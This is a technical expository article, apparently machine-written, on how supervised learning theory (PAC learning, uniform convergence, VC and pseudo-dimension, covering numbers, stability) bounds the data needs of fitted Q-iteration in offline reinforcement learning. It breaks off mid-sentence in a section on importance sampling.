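# Fitted Q-iteration and uniform convergence: how supervised learning theory bounds the data needs of value-based reinforcement learning

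## Fitted Q-iteration and the question of how much data it needs

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. An agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves on to a new situation, and the aim is to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most of the field's famous successes come from programs that practise in a simulator. Medicine, online teaching and product recommendation often lack a good simulator because their environments consist largely of people, and trying out bad decisions on people does harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, give this as the main reason to learn from logs of past decisions without new interaction, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning.

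Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is one of the simplest algorithms for value-based reinforcement learning. It turns the problem into a series of ordinary regressions, each using labels computed from the previous one's result. Statistical learning theory gives good bounds on how many examples a regression needs. It is much less clear whether those bounds carry over to FQI, and what extra data or assumptions that would require.

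### Markov decision processes and the Bellman operator

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) between 0 and a maximum Rmax, a discount factor γ in [0, 1), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

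A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. Its return is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, so roughly a hundred future steps matter when γ = 0.99. No policy's return can exceed Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ).

In a toy example, a machine is either good or worn, and each day its operator either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn the next day with probability one half. Running a worn machine earns 0.3, and the machine stays worn. Repairing a machine earns nothing and ensures that it is good the next day. The discount factor γ is 0.5, which is very low but keeps the arithmetic short, and Vmax is then 2. The only real decision is whether to run or repair a worn machine.

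The Q-function of a policy π gives, for every state s and action a, the expected discounted reward of taking a in s and following π from then on. Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. Given Q*, an agent can act optimally without a model of the environment, because the best action in s is the one with the largest Q*(s,a). The greedy policy of any function f chooses the action with the largest f(s,a) in each state s.

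The tool for computing Q* is the Bellman operator T, which maps a function f to another function Tf:

(Tf)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a' of f(s',a') ]

where the expectation runs over the next state s'. The function Tf combines one step of true reward with f's estimate of everything afterwards. Q* is the function that T leaves unchanged, Q* = TQ*. In the machine example Q* is 1.6 for running a good machine, 0.8 for repairing a good one, 0.7 for running a worn one and 0.8 for repairing a worn one. To check the first entry: 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.8) = 1.6. A worn machine therefore deserves a repair, by a margin of 0.1.

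Value iteration finds Q* by starting from some function f₀, here zero everywhere, and applying T again and again:

| State, action | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 0 | 1 | 1.325 | 1.456 | 1.6 |
| good, repair | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.8 |
| worn, run | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| worn, repair | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.8 |
| largest gap to Q* | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |

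The function f₁ contains only immediate rewards, so its greedy policy runs the worn machine. The function f₂ also includes the reward from a second step. For example, the value of running a good machine is now 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3) = 1.325. The greedy policy correctly switches to repairing the worn machine, although the values are still off by as much as 0.3.

The last row at least halves with every step, and this holds in general, with γ in place of one half. Take any two functions f and g. In Tf − Tg the rewards cancel, and what remains is γ times the expected difference between the maximum of f and the maximum of g at the next state. Two maxima can't differ by more than the functions themselves differ at their worst point. Writing ‖·‖∞ for the maximum norm, the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs, this gives

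‖Tf − Tg‖∞ ≤ γ ‖f − g‖∞.

Setting g = Q* and applying the inequality k times gives ‖f_k − Q*‖∞ ≤ γᵏ ‖f₀ − Q*‖∞. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds its study of neural networks on this geometric convergence. The inequality also shows that T has only one fixed point, since two fixed points a distance d > 0 apart would need d ≤ γd, which is impossible when γ < 1. These ideas go back to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming of the 1950s. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) gives a version for continuous states and actions, which needs some continuity of the rewards and transitions.

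An accurate f yields a good greedy policy, but the policy's loss can be larger than the error in f. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Fitted Q Iteration*, bound this loss by 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in f. The bound can be very loose. For f₁ in the table it allows a loss of 3.2, which is more than Vmax and so rules out nothing, while the greedy policy, which keeps running a worn machine, earns 0.6 from the worn state instead of 0.8.

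### The algorithm

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, the rewards, and a table with one entry per state-action pair. FQI replaces the probabilities and rewards with data, and the table with regression. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel named the algorithm in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005), though Ernst and colleagues had already described it in 2003. Geoffrey Gordon's earlier fitted value iteration was similar but assumed a fully known model of the environment, and Dirk Ormoneit and Śaunak Sen (2002) had worked from data but only with kernel regression.

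Fitted Q-iteration takes as input n tuples (s, a, r, s') and a function class F. Each tuple records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. F is the set of candidate Q-functions, and might contain linear functions, regression trees or neural networks of a fixed architecture.

1. Start with some f₀, for instance zero everywhere.
2. In round k, compute for every tuple the label y = r + γ · max over a' of f_{k−1}(s',a').
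3. Let f_k be the function in F with the smallest sum of squared errors (f(s,a) − y)² over all tuples.
4. After K rounds, return the greedy policy of f_K.

The inputs (s,a) stay the same in every round, and only the labels change. The first round is a regression on immediate rewards, the second estimates the best return over two steps, and each later round adds one more step.

A log of the machine might contain the tuples (good, run, 1, good) and (good, run, 1, worn). In round two, with f₁ from the table, their labels are 1.5 and 1.15. Neither equals the true value Tf₁(good, run) = 1.325, but their mean does, and least squares fits the mean. This is why regression can stand in for the Bellman operator. If three of four logged runs happened to leave the machine good, the fitted value would instead be 1.4125. Any bound on the data FQI needs has to control this sampling error in every round.

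Q* solves f = Tf, but searching F directly for the function with the smallest squared error against its own labels, r + γ · max f(s',a'), can miss Q* because the labels are noisy. For running a good machine, Q* produces the labels 1.8 and 1.4 with equal probability, so its average squared error there is 0.04 even though it is exactly right. A function that gives good and worn machines more similar values has less noise in its labels, and the search would choose some such function over Q* even with unlimited data. Jamieson points out in the university lecture *Fitted Q-Iteration* that FQI avoids this by computing its labels from f_{k−1}, which is already fixed, so the noise adds the same constant to every candidate's average error and doesn't affect which candidate has the smallest error.

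In exchange, FQI loses the guarantee of convergence. The contraction argument covers only exact applications of T, and FQI approximates T with a least-squares fit within F. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that the sequence f₁, f₂, … may oscillate forever, but that useful guarantees are still possible. Ernst and colleagues tested FQI on a small problem in which a point moves left or right along a line, using a single regression tree and 2,010 tuples. The successive functions never quite settled, because the tree changed shape in every round, but the return of the greedy policy barely changed after the fifth round. They also proved that FQI converges when the regression method predicts with averages of the labels whose weights stay fixed from round to round, as nearest-neighbour methods do. With some other regression methods,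 their estimates grew without limit.

FQI is closely related to the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained to play Atari video games in 2015. DQN stores its experience in a replay memory and trains a neural network on random samples from it. It computes the maximum in the label with a second network, a copy of the first that is updated only at intervals. The training between two updates of the copy corresponds roughly to one round of FQI. Chen and Jiang treat DQN with a slowly updated copy as a stochastic approximation of FQI, and Fan and colleagues show that DQN reduces to FQI with neural networks under the assumptions of independent samples and large batches. Unlike FQI in its basic form, DQN collects new data as it learns.

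### Sample complexity

Ernst and colleagues also tested FQI on a car that has to reach the top of a hill quickly without going too fast. A thousand episodes of random driving produced 58,090 tuples, only 18 of which contained the reward for arriving. FQI with tree bagging, which uses an ensemble of trees, learned a policy from this data with an average return of about 0.30, compared with an optimum of 0.36. With a hundred episodes, only two of which reached the top, the same method scored −0.09 and a different tree ensemble scored 0.12.

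Experiments like this one show how much data was enough for one car on one hill. Sample complexity is a more general measure. For an allowed loss ε and an allowed probability of failure δ, it is the number of tuples needed to guarantee, with probability at least 1−δ, that the return of the final policy is within ε·Vmax of the optimum. In the machine example, the policy that runs worn machines loses 0.2 when it starts from a worn one. That is a tenth of Vmax, so from there the policy meets the standard for ε = 0.1 and fails any stricter one. The number of rounds is a separate and easier matter, since extra rounds take computation but no data. For exact value iteration, Ernst and colleagues bound the loss after K rounds by 2γᴷRmax/(1−γ)², so 757 rounds are enough when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

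Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the usual guarantees don't depend on the number of possible inputs. Many reinforcement learning algorithms of the time needed an amount of data that grew with the number of states, which is impractical for most interesting problems. For example, thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion states. Counting outcomes separately for each state-action pair has the same problem. Krishnamurthy's lecture notes, *Batch reinforcement learning and fitted Q iteration* (2020), derive a bound for fitted Q-iteration that requires every pair to appear in the data with at least some minimum probability. With N pairs, that minimum is at most 1/N, so the data requirement grows at least in proportion to N.

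For FQI the hope is to pay for the size of F instead. Chen and Jiang proved a bound of this type in 2019. Their theorem assumes a finite class F and independent tuples, and lets the number of rounds go to infinity. Up to a constant factor, the number of tuples that suffices is

n = C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1−γ)⁴).

The bound on n does not depend on the number of states. It depends on the size of the function class only through ln|F|, which merely doubles when the class grows from a million candidate functions to a million million. The effective horizon has a much larger effect, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies n by ten thousand.

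The logarithm comes from uniform convergence, the property that empirical averages lie close to their expectations for all functions in a class at the same time. This part of the argument carries over from supervised learning theory almost unchanged, but the other ingredients have no counterpart there. C, the concentrability coefficient, measures how badly the data can under-represent the states and actions that some policy would reach. If the machine's log contains no repairs, C is infinite, and more logging of the same kind doesn't help. The theorem also requires completeness, which means that Tf belongs to F whenever f does. According to Jiang and Xie's survey, it is often not enough for F to contain Q*.

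Haußmann and colleagues (2026) extend the result to data that the learner gathers as it goes and to continuous actions. With finitely many actions, their bound on the loss shrinks like n^(−1/2), as in Chen and Jiang's theorem, so halving it takes four times the data. With continuous actions, the rate worsens with each added action dimension, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on it across the problems they consider.

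Behind all these conditions lie three differences between FQI and an ordinary regression problem:

- The labels depend on the current estimate.
- The tuples come from trajectories, in which each state follows from the last.
- The policy's return depends on the states that the policy itself visits, and those may not be the states in the data.

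## PAC learning and uniform convergence in supervised learning

Each round of fitted Q-iteration is a regression, so a bound on its data needs starts from the theory of a single regression with ordinary labels. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard account. Its central argument takes two lines and requires one condition, and most of the theory consists of ways to establish that condition for increasingly rich function classes.

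### Learning from examples

A learning algorithm receives a sample S of n examples z₁, …, z_n, which are independent draws from an unknown distribution D. In classification and regression an example is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label. The algorithm then picks a function f from a class F. A loss ℓ(f,z) measures how badly f does on one example: in classification it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and in regression it is usually the squared error (f(x) − y)². Two averages of the loss matter:

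- the risk L(f), which is the expected loss of f on a new draw from D
- the empirical risk L_S(f), which is the average loss of f on the n examples in S

The goal is to find a function with small risk, but D is unknown, so only the empirical risk is computable. The obvious method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the function in F with the smallest empirical risk. The regression step of FQI is ERM with squared loss, where x is a state-action pair and y is the computed label.

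Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a criterion for whether a method like this works. A class F is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a sample size n(ε,δ) such that, given at least n(ε,δ) examples, the algorithm returns a function with risk at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The same n(ε,δ) must work for every distribution of inputs and every labelling function in F. The δ allows for a rare, unrepresentative sample, such as one that repeats a single input, and the ε allows for fine details of D that a finite sample misses.

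Valiant's definition presupposes a function in F that labels everything correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the word realizability for this, and it is not the same thing as realizability in reinforcement learning, where the word means that F contains Q*. Noisy labels like those in the machine example rule out the supervised version, because even the correct function then has a positive squared error. Agnostic PAC learning, which David Haussler formalized in 1992, drops the assumption and changes the goal. With probability at least 1−δ, the function f̂ that the algorithm returns must satisfy

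L(f̂) ≤ min over f in F of L(f) + ε.

The guarantee compares f̂ with the best function in F because no algorithm does well on every problem. The book's no-free-lunch theorem shows this for binary classification. For any algorithm and any sample size n below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 the function the algorithm chooses has an error rate of at least 1/8. The proof spreads the probability evenly over 2n inputs. The sample reveals the labels of at most half of them, and the other labels could be anything. Averaged over all possible labellings, any algorithm is wrong on half of the inputs it has not seen, which is at least a quarter of the total.

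Prior knowledge therefore enters through the choice of F. The risk of f̂ is the sum of the approximation error, which is the smallest risk in F, and the estimation error, which is the amount by which f̂ exceeds that minimum. More data reduces only the estimation error. A larger F can lower the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Sample complexity bounds concern only the estimation error.

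### Why uniform convergence is enough

For a function chosen in advance, the empirical risk approaches the risk as n grows, by the law of large numbers. ERM instead uses the data to choose its function, so this guarantee does not apply directly. Suppose F contains a million functions that each guess binary labels by coin flips, so each has risk 1/2. The probability that a given function labels 20 examples correctly is 1 in 1,048,576, so on average about one function in F gets all 20 right. If such a function exists, ERM picks one with empirical risk 0, even though its risk is 1/2.

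The remedy is to require accuracy for the whole class at once. A sample is ε-representative if |L_S(f) − L(f)| ≤ ε for every f in F. If a sample is ε/2-representative, then for every f in F

L(f̂) ≤ L_S(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(f) + ε/2 ≤ L(f) + ε.

The outer steps use representativeness, first for f̂ and then for f, and the middle step holds because f̂ minimizes the empirical risk. Taking f to be the best function in F gives the agnostic PAC guarantee. A class has the uniform convergence property if there is a single sample size, valid for all distributions, such that any larger sample is ε-representative with probability at least 1−δ.

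The argument does not depend on what the functions in F look like or on how the algorithm searches for the minimum. If the empirical risk of f̂ exceeds the minimum by η, the guarantee worsens by exactly η. This matters for neural networks, where training is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

### Finite classes

For a finite class, uniform convergence follows from two facts. One is Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. If n independent random values lie between 0 and 1 and share the same mean, the probability that their average misses that mean by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). When the loss lies in [0, 1] this applies to L_S(f) for any single f that does not depend on the data. The other is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Together they give

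P(some f in F has |L_S(f) − L(f)| > ε) ≤ 2|F|·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2|F|/δ)/(2ε²). The two-line proof needs accuracy ε/2, which multiplies this by four, so ERM succeeds with

n ≥ 2·ln(2|F|/δ)/ε².

For a million functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × ln(40,000,000) = 200 × 17.5, or about 3,500 examples. The cost of changing each quantity is very uneven:

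| Functions in F | ε | δ | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3,501 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 4,422 |
| 1 million million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6,264 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14,004 |

The number of samples needed grows logarithmically with the number of functions |F| and with 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, but quadratically with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The ln(|F|/δ)/ε² factor in Chen and Jiang's bound on FQI comes from this uniform convergence bound.

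If the loss ranges over [a, b] instead of [0, 1], the sample size grows by a factor of (b−a)². In FQI, the labels and candidate functions lie between 0 and Vmax, so the squared error can reach Vmax² and the factor is Vmax⁴. In the machine example, Vmax is 2, so reaching an error of 0.1 on the original scale would take 16 times as many examples, about 56,000. The effective horizon enters the bounds partly through this factor.

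When some function in F makes no errors, the required sample size scales with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². A function with risk above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), so the union bound gives n ≥ ln(|F|/δ)/ε, or 169 examples instead of 3,501. For squared loss, Bernstein's inequality gives a similar reduction even with noisy labels, because it takes the variance of the loss into account.

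### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Linear functions, regression trees with real-valued thresholds and neural networks form infinite classes, for which ln|F| is infinite. A crude solution is to count only the functions a computer can represent. If it stores each parameter in 64 bits, a class with d parameters has at most 2^(64d) members, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get a sufficient sample of (128d + 2·ln(2/δ))/ε². With ten parameters and the same ε and δ as before, that is about 129,000 examples. The estimate is usable but odd, since the data requirement would roughly double if the programmer switched to 128-bit numbers.

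The union bound is wasteful because it treats every function as a separate opportunity for error, although functions that give the same labels on the sample have the same empirical risk. A better measure counts the different labellings that the class can produce on a finite set of points. A class of binary classifiers shatters a set of points if it contains a function for each possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold functions on the real line (1 below some number a, 0 above it) have VC dimension 1, because they shatter any single point but no pair: no threshold gives 0 to the smaller point and 1 to the larger. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4.

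Linear classifiers, which return 1 when w·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise for a weight vector w with d entries, have VC dimension d. They shatter the d unit vectors, since setting the i-th weight to +1 or −1 gives the i-th unit vector the label 1 or 0. They cannot shatter any set of d+1 points, because d+1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. Some combination a₁x₁ + … + a_{d+1}x_{d+1} therefore equals zero, with at least one negative coefficient (after flipping all the signs if necessary). No w can give label 1 to the points with positive coefficients and label 0 to those with negative ones. If one did, each term a_i(w·x_i) would be at least 0 for positive a_i and strictly greater than 0 for negative a_i, so the terms would have a positive sum, but their sum must be zero.

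In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but not always. The classifiers that round 0.5·sin(θx) up to an integer have a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension.

A class with finite VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d different labellings of n points once n exceeds d+1, by a lemma that Sauer, Shelah and Perles proved independently around 1972. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is at most about 10²⁴ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings.

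Turning this count into uniform convergence takes one more step, because the risk L(f) depends on all inputs, not only those in the sample. The proof introduces a second sample S′ of the same size. L(f) is the expected value of L_S′(f), so the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is on average no greater than the largest gap between the empirical risks on the two samples. This second gap depends on only 2n points, on which F has at most (2en/d)^d behaviours. All the examples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′ on the flip of a coin does not change the expected largest gap. With these random swaps, the gap for each behaviour is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as before, with d·ln(2en/d) in place of ln|F|. That quantity grows only logarithmically with n, so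 a large enough sample makes the bound as small as desired.

By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, four conditions are equivalent for binary classification with the 0–1 loss: F has the uniform convergence property, ERM is an agnostic PAC learner for F, F is PAC learnable by some method, and the VC dimension d of F is finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the uniform convergence part in 1971. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) connected it to PAC learning and showed that max((4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε)) examples are enough for any method whose output agrees with all of them. With d = 10, that is about 5,600 examples at the usual ε and δ. In the agnostic case, the necessary and sufficient sample size is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

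The theorem establishes how data needs scale, but its constants are not useful for predicting how many examples a learner will need. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's explicit agnostic bound gives about 1.3 million examples for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Later work has mostly closed the remaining gaps in the scaling. In the error-free case, the upper bound had an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which Steve Hanneke removed in 2016 with an algorithm that takes a majority vote over many empirical risk minimizers.

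### Capacity of real-valued functions

Q-functions take real values, so FQI needs versions of these tools for regression. The pseudo-dimension is the most direct extension. Each function f in F defines a classifier that takes an input x and a number t and returns 1 if t ≤ f(x). The pseudo-dimension of F is the VC dimension of this class of classifiers. Equivalently, it is the largest number of points at which one can fix heights so that functions in F pass above and below them in every possible pattern.

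For linear functions f(x) = w·x with d weights, the condition t ≤ w·x is the same as (w, −1)·(x, t) ≥ 0. This is a linear classifier in d+1 dimensions, so the pseudo-dimension is at most d+1, the value given in *Covering Number Estimates* (Szepesvári and Chandak, 2023). Q-value tables for the machine example are linear functions of four indicator features, one per state-action pair, so their pseudo-dimension is at most 5. Szepesvári and Chandak also note that applying a monotone function to the outputs never raises the pseudo-dimension, so clipping Q-functions to the range [0, Vmax] does not raise it.

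Covering numbers are a more flexible measure. Evaluating a function in F on the sample gives a list of n numbers. The covering number at resolution r is the smallest number of lists such that every function's list is within average distance r of one of them. An infinite class behaves almost like a finite one whose size is the covering number, with an additional error of about r.

The count is easy for linear functions with d weights. Their lists lie in a d-dimensional subspace, so each list can be described by d coordinates along perpendicular unit vectors. If no list is longer than c, each coordinate lies between −c and c. A grid with spacing r/√d along each axis then has a point within distance r of every list, and it needs about (2c√d/r)^d points, regardless of n. With d = 10 and r = c/10, this is about 10¹⁸ points, with a natural logarithm of 41. The infinite class thus needs about three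 times as much data as the million functions from before, whose logarithm is 14.

Haussler proved that something similar holds for every class with finite pseudo-dimension. Haussler (1991), in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube*, considered sets of binary strings of length n with VC dimension d, and bounded how many strings such a set can hold if any two of them differ in at least k places. The bound is (cn/(k+d))^d for a constant c, and it improved on an earlier bound that had an additional logarithmic factor inside the bracket. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, use the version for real-valued functions, published in 1995. A class with pseudo-dimension V and values in [0, M] has a covering number at resolution r of at most

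e(V+1)·(2eM/r)^V.

Linear functions of ten features have V = 11, so with r = M/10 the logarithm is 47, close to the 41 from the grid.

David Pollard's 1984 inequality gives a uniform convergence bound for infinite classes, as Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound do for finite ones. For functions with values in [0, 1], the probability that some empirical average differs from its expectation by more than ε is at most 8·N·exp(−nε²/128), where N is the expected covering number at resolution ε/8. The bound has the same form as the finite-class bound, but the constant in the exponent is 256 times smaller. For squared-error regression on ten features, with values in [0, 1] and the usual ε and δ, it gives a sample size of roughly 4.6 million. Practitioners fit ten weights with far fewer examples. Nearly all of the excess comes from the proof technique, and FQI bounds that rely on Pollard's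 inequality have the same problem.

Rademacher complexity avoids counting altogether. Attach to each example an independent random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well some function in the class can match the signs:

Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σ σ_i f(z_i) ].

A class that can match any pattern of random signs can fit pure noise. The swapping argument from the VC proof shows that the largest amount by which risk exceeds empirical risk is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. If the slope of the loss is at most ρ, the complexity of the losses is at most ρ times that of the functions themselves.

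For linear functions w·x, where w has length at most B and every x_i has length at most R, the maximum of Σσ_i w·x_i over w for given signs is B times the length of Σσ_i x_i. The expected squared length of that sum is Σ|x_i|², because the cross terms average to zero, so the expected length is at most R√n. Dividing by n shows that the Rademacher complexity is at most BR/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of features, so it holds even for kernel methods with infinitely many features. With B = R = 1, labels in [−1, 1], absolute-error loss and 3,501 examples, the book's theorem bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk by 0.126 with probability 0.95. The complexity of the class accounts for 0.034 of this bound. The other 0.092 comes from the confidence level and would remain even if the class contained only one function.

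The best measure depends on what one knows about the problem. Counting weights suits a small set of features, while bounding the length of w suits a very large set that can be combined without large weights. Neural networks usually have an enormous number of weights, and it is harder to decide how to measure their capacity.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these bounds share four premises about the data and the loss, and FQI can violate every one of them.

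Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and swapping examples between samples is harmless because they all come from a single distribution. Tuples from the same trajectory are not independent, so the number of independent pieces of evidence in the car data of Ernst and colleagues was much nearer to the thousand episodes than to the number of tuples. Whether Chen and Jiang's assumption of independent tuples is reasonable depends on how the data were collected, but FQI itself works on both independent and dependent tuples.

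Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed function f and a loss fixed before the data are drawn, and the union bound extends the guarantee to an f chosen using the data. In round k of FQI, the loss is the squared distance to r + γ·max f_{k−1}(s′,a′), and f_{k−1} was fitted to the same tuples. The first round is safe because f₀ is fixed, but from the second round on, the proof as it stands does not apply. Munos and Szepesvári point out the same problem in fitted value iteration, a close relative of FQI that learns one value per state with the help of a simulator. Using fresh data in every round removes the problem, but K rounds then require K times as many samples.

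Supervised learning also assumes that the label y is an observed sample of the quantity to be predicted. FQI computes its label partly from its own previous estimate, so a perfect regression in round k recovers Tf_{k−1}, not Q*. The agnostic guarantee is also less useful here, because it only ensures that f_k is nearly as good as the best function in F for that round's target, and that function may fit Tf_{k−1} poorly even when F contains Q*. No amount of data fixes this, which is why Chen and Jiang assume completeness.

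FQI's labels have the right average once f_{k−1} is fixed. Fitted value iteration's labels are biased upward because it estimates the value of each action from simulated outcomes and then takes the maximum, and the maximum of noisy averages is too high on average. Munos and Szepesvári reduce this bias by simulating each action many times. Their total number of samples per round grows like ε^(−6) for a squared-error fit, compared with ε^(−4) for an ordinary regression under the same analysis.

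Finally, PAC learning measures risk on the same distribution that produced the examples, since L(f) is defined as the expected loss under D. In FQI this distribution is the data distribution μ, so L(f) can be small even if f has large errors in states that are rare under μ but that the greedy policy visits often. The concentrability coefficient C bounds how many times larger the average error can be under the policy's distribution than under μ.

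The proofs also need a bounded loss, which FQI has as long as all functions in F take values between 0 and Vmax.

### Learning without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning. It is also necessary in binary classification, by the fundamental theorem, and in regression with squared loss, as Alon and colleagues proved in 1997. It is not always necessary in Vapnik's general setting of learning, although it once seemed natural to expect that it would be. This setting allows any bounded loss ℓ(f,z), with no need for a label or a prediction, and includes clustering, density estimation and many optimization problems. Vapnik knew of trivial exceptions. For example, if we take a class without uniform convergence and add one function that has lower loss than all the others on every example, ERM will always choose that function and learning will succeed. He excluded such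 cases with a stricter definition of success, under which uniform convergence is again necessary.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) found nontrivial exceptions in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. One is locating the centre of a distribution when some coordinates are missing. A candidate h is a vector of length at most 1. An example consists of a point x and a vector α with a 0 or 1 for each coordinate, and the loss is the distance between h and x over the coordinates where α is 1. Suppose x is always the origin and the entries of α are fair coin flips. The best candidate is then the origin, with risk 0.

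With n examples and 2ⁿ coordinates, the probability is over 63% that some coordinate has its switch at 0 in every example. The unit vector along that coordinate has empirical risk 0, so ERM may return it, but its risk is 1/2. This can happen with 20 examples and about a million coordinates, for instance, and with infinitely many coordinates it happens for every sample size. ERM could still happen to return the origin, but adding a small term to the loss makes the minimizer unique. That minimizer has risk at least 1/2, while the best candidate has risk at most 0.01.

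The problem is still learnable by minimizing the empirical risk plus (λ/2)|h|², with λ shrinking like 1/√n. If the loss is convex in h and changes by at most G times the distance h moves, and every candidate h has length at most B, then the excess risk is at most about 4GB/√(δn) with probability 1−δ. For G = B = 1 and the usual ε and δ, this requires a little over 32,000 examples in any number of dimensions.

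The proof relies on stability rather than on comparing risk and empirical risk across the class. Stability means that replacing one example hardly changes the output. Suppose replacing one example moves the minimizer by a distance m. Because of the added term, the original objective at the new minimizer is at least (λ/2)m² above its minimum. This gap is also at most 2Gm/n, because the old and new objectives differ in only one of n examples. So m is at most 4G/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(λn). This limits overfitting because the expected gap between the output's risk and its empirical risk equals the average change in the loss on an example when a fresh draw replaces that example in the sample.

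Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that uniform convergence fails even among arbitrarily short vectors, so the added term does not work by shrinking the class to short vectors on which uniform convergence would hold. No length limit chosen in advance works for all distributions either, since the limit must go to 0 if x is always the origin and to 1 if x is always a particular unit vector.

Their general theorem replaces uniform convergence with stability. A problem in Vapnik's setting is learnable if and only if it has a stable learning rule whose empirical risk approaches the minimum as n grows. In classification, any rule that approaches the minimum succeeds if the problem is learnable, but in the general setting some of these rules fail, so the choice of rule matters as well as the choice of class.

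Two later results show how much the settings differ. In 2016 Vitaly Feldman proved that for some convex problems in d dimensions ERM needs a sample proportional to d, whereas the 2010 example had shown only a logarithmic dependence. In 2019 Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem whose learnability cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, so no quantity like the VC dimension can characterize learnability in general.

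Each round of FQI is a squared-loss regression, a setting where learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent. A guarantee for one round that holds for every data distribution and every set of bounded labels therefore requires uniform convergence over F. Only further knowledge about the labels or the distribution can relax this requirement.

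## Estimating the return of every policy at once

We can apply uniform convergence to reinforcement learning without regression by treating each policy as a hypothesis, estimating its return from the data, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate. Let J(π) be the return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its estimate. If |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε·Vmax/2 for every π in a policy class Π, the two-line argument for ERM shows that the return of the chosen policy is within ε·Vmax of the best in Π.

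It is difficult to estimate the returns of many policies from the same data. A labelled photograph shows whether each classifier in a class is right about it, but a trajectory, the record of states, actions and rewards from one run, directly shows the return of only those policies that would have taken the same actions. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) identify this as the reason the sample complexity question is harder than in supervised learning. Running each policy separately takes data proportional to the number of policies, |Π|, and the aim is to need only an amount proportional to ln|Π|.

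### Importance sampling

Suppose the data consist of n independent trajectories of H steps each, and the logging policy chose action a in state s with a known probability π_D(a|s). Importance sampling estimates the return of another policy π by multiplying the return of each logged trajectory by the weight

w = product over all steps t of π(a_t|s_t) / π_D(a_t|s_t)

and averaging the results. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so w is the ratio of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π_D. The weighted average therefore has the right expected value, provided that the logging policy sometimes takes every action that π might take.

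The method has no settings to tune and works even if the recorded states leave out something that affects the future, two advantages listed by Jiang (2024), in *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning*. Its weakness is the size of the weights. If A is the largest ratio of action probabilities at a single step, w can be as large as A^H. Hoeffding's inequality would then require a number of trajectories proportional to A^(2H). Bernstein's inequality does better because the weights average 1, so the mean of w² is at most A^H. Jiang and Xie derive from this that, with probability at least 1−δ and up to a constant factor,

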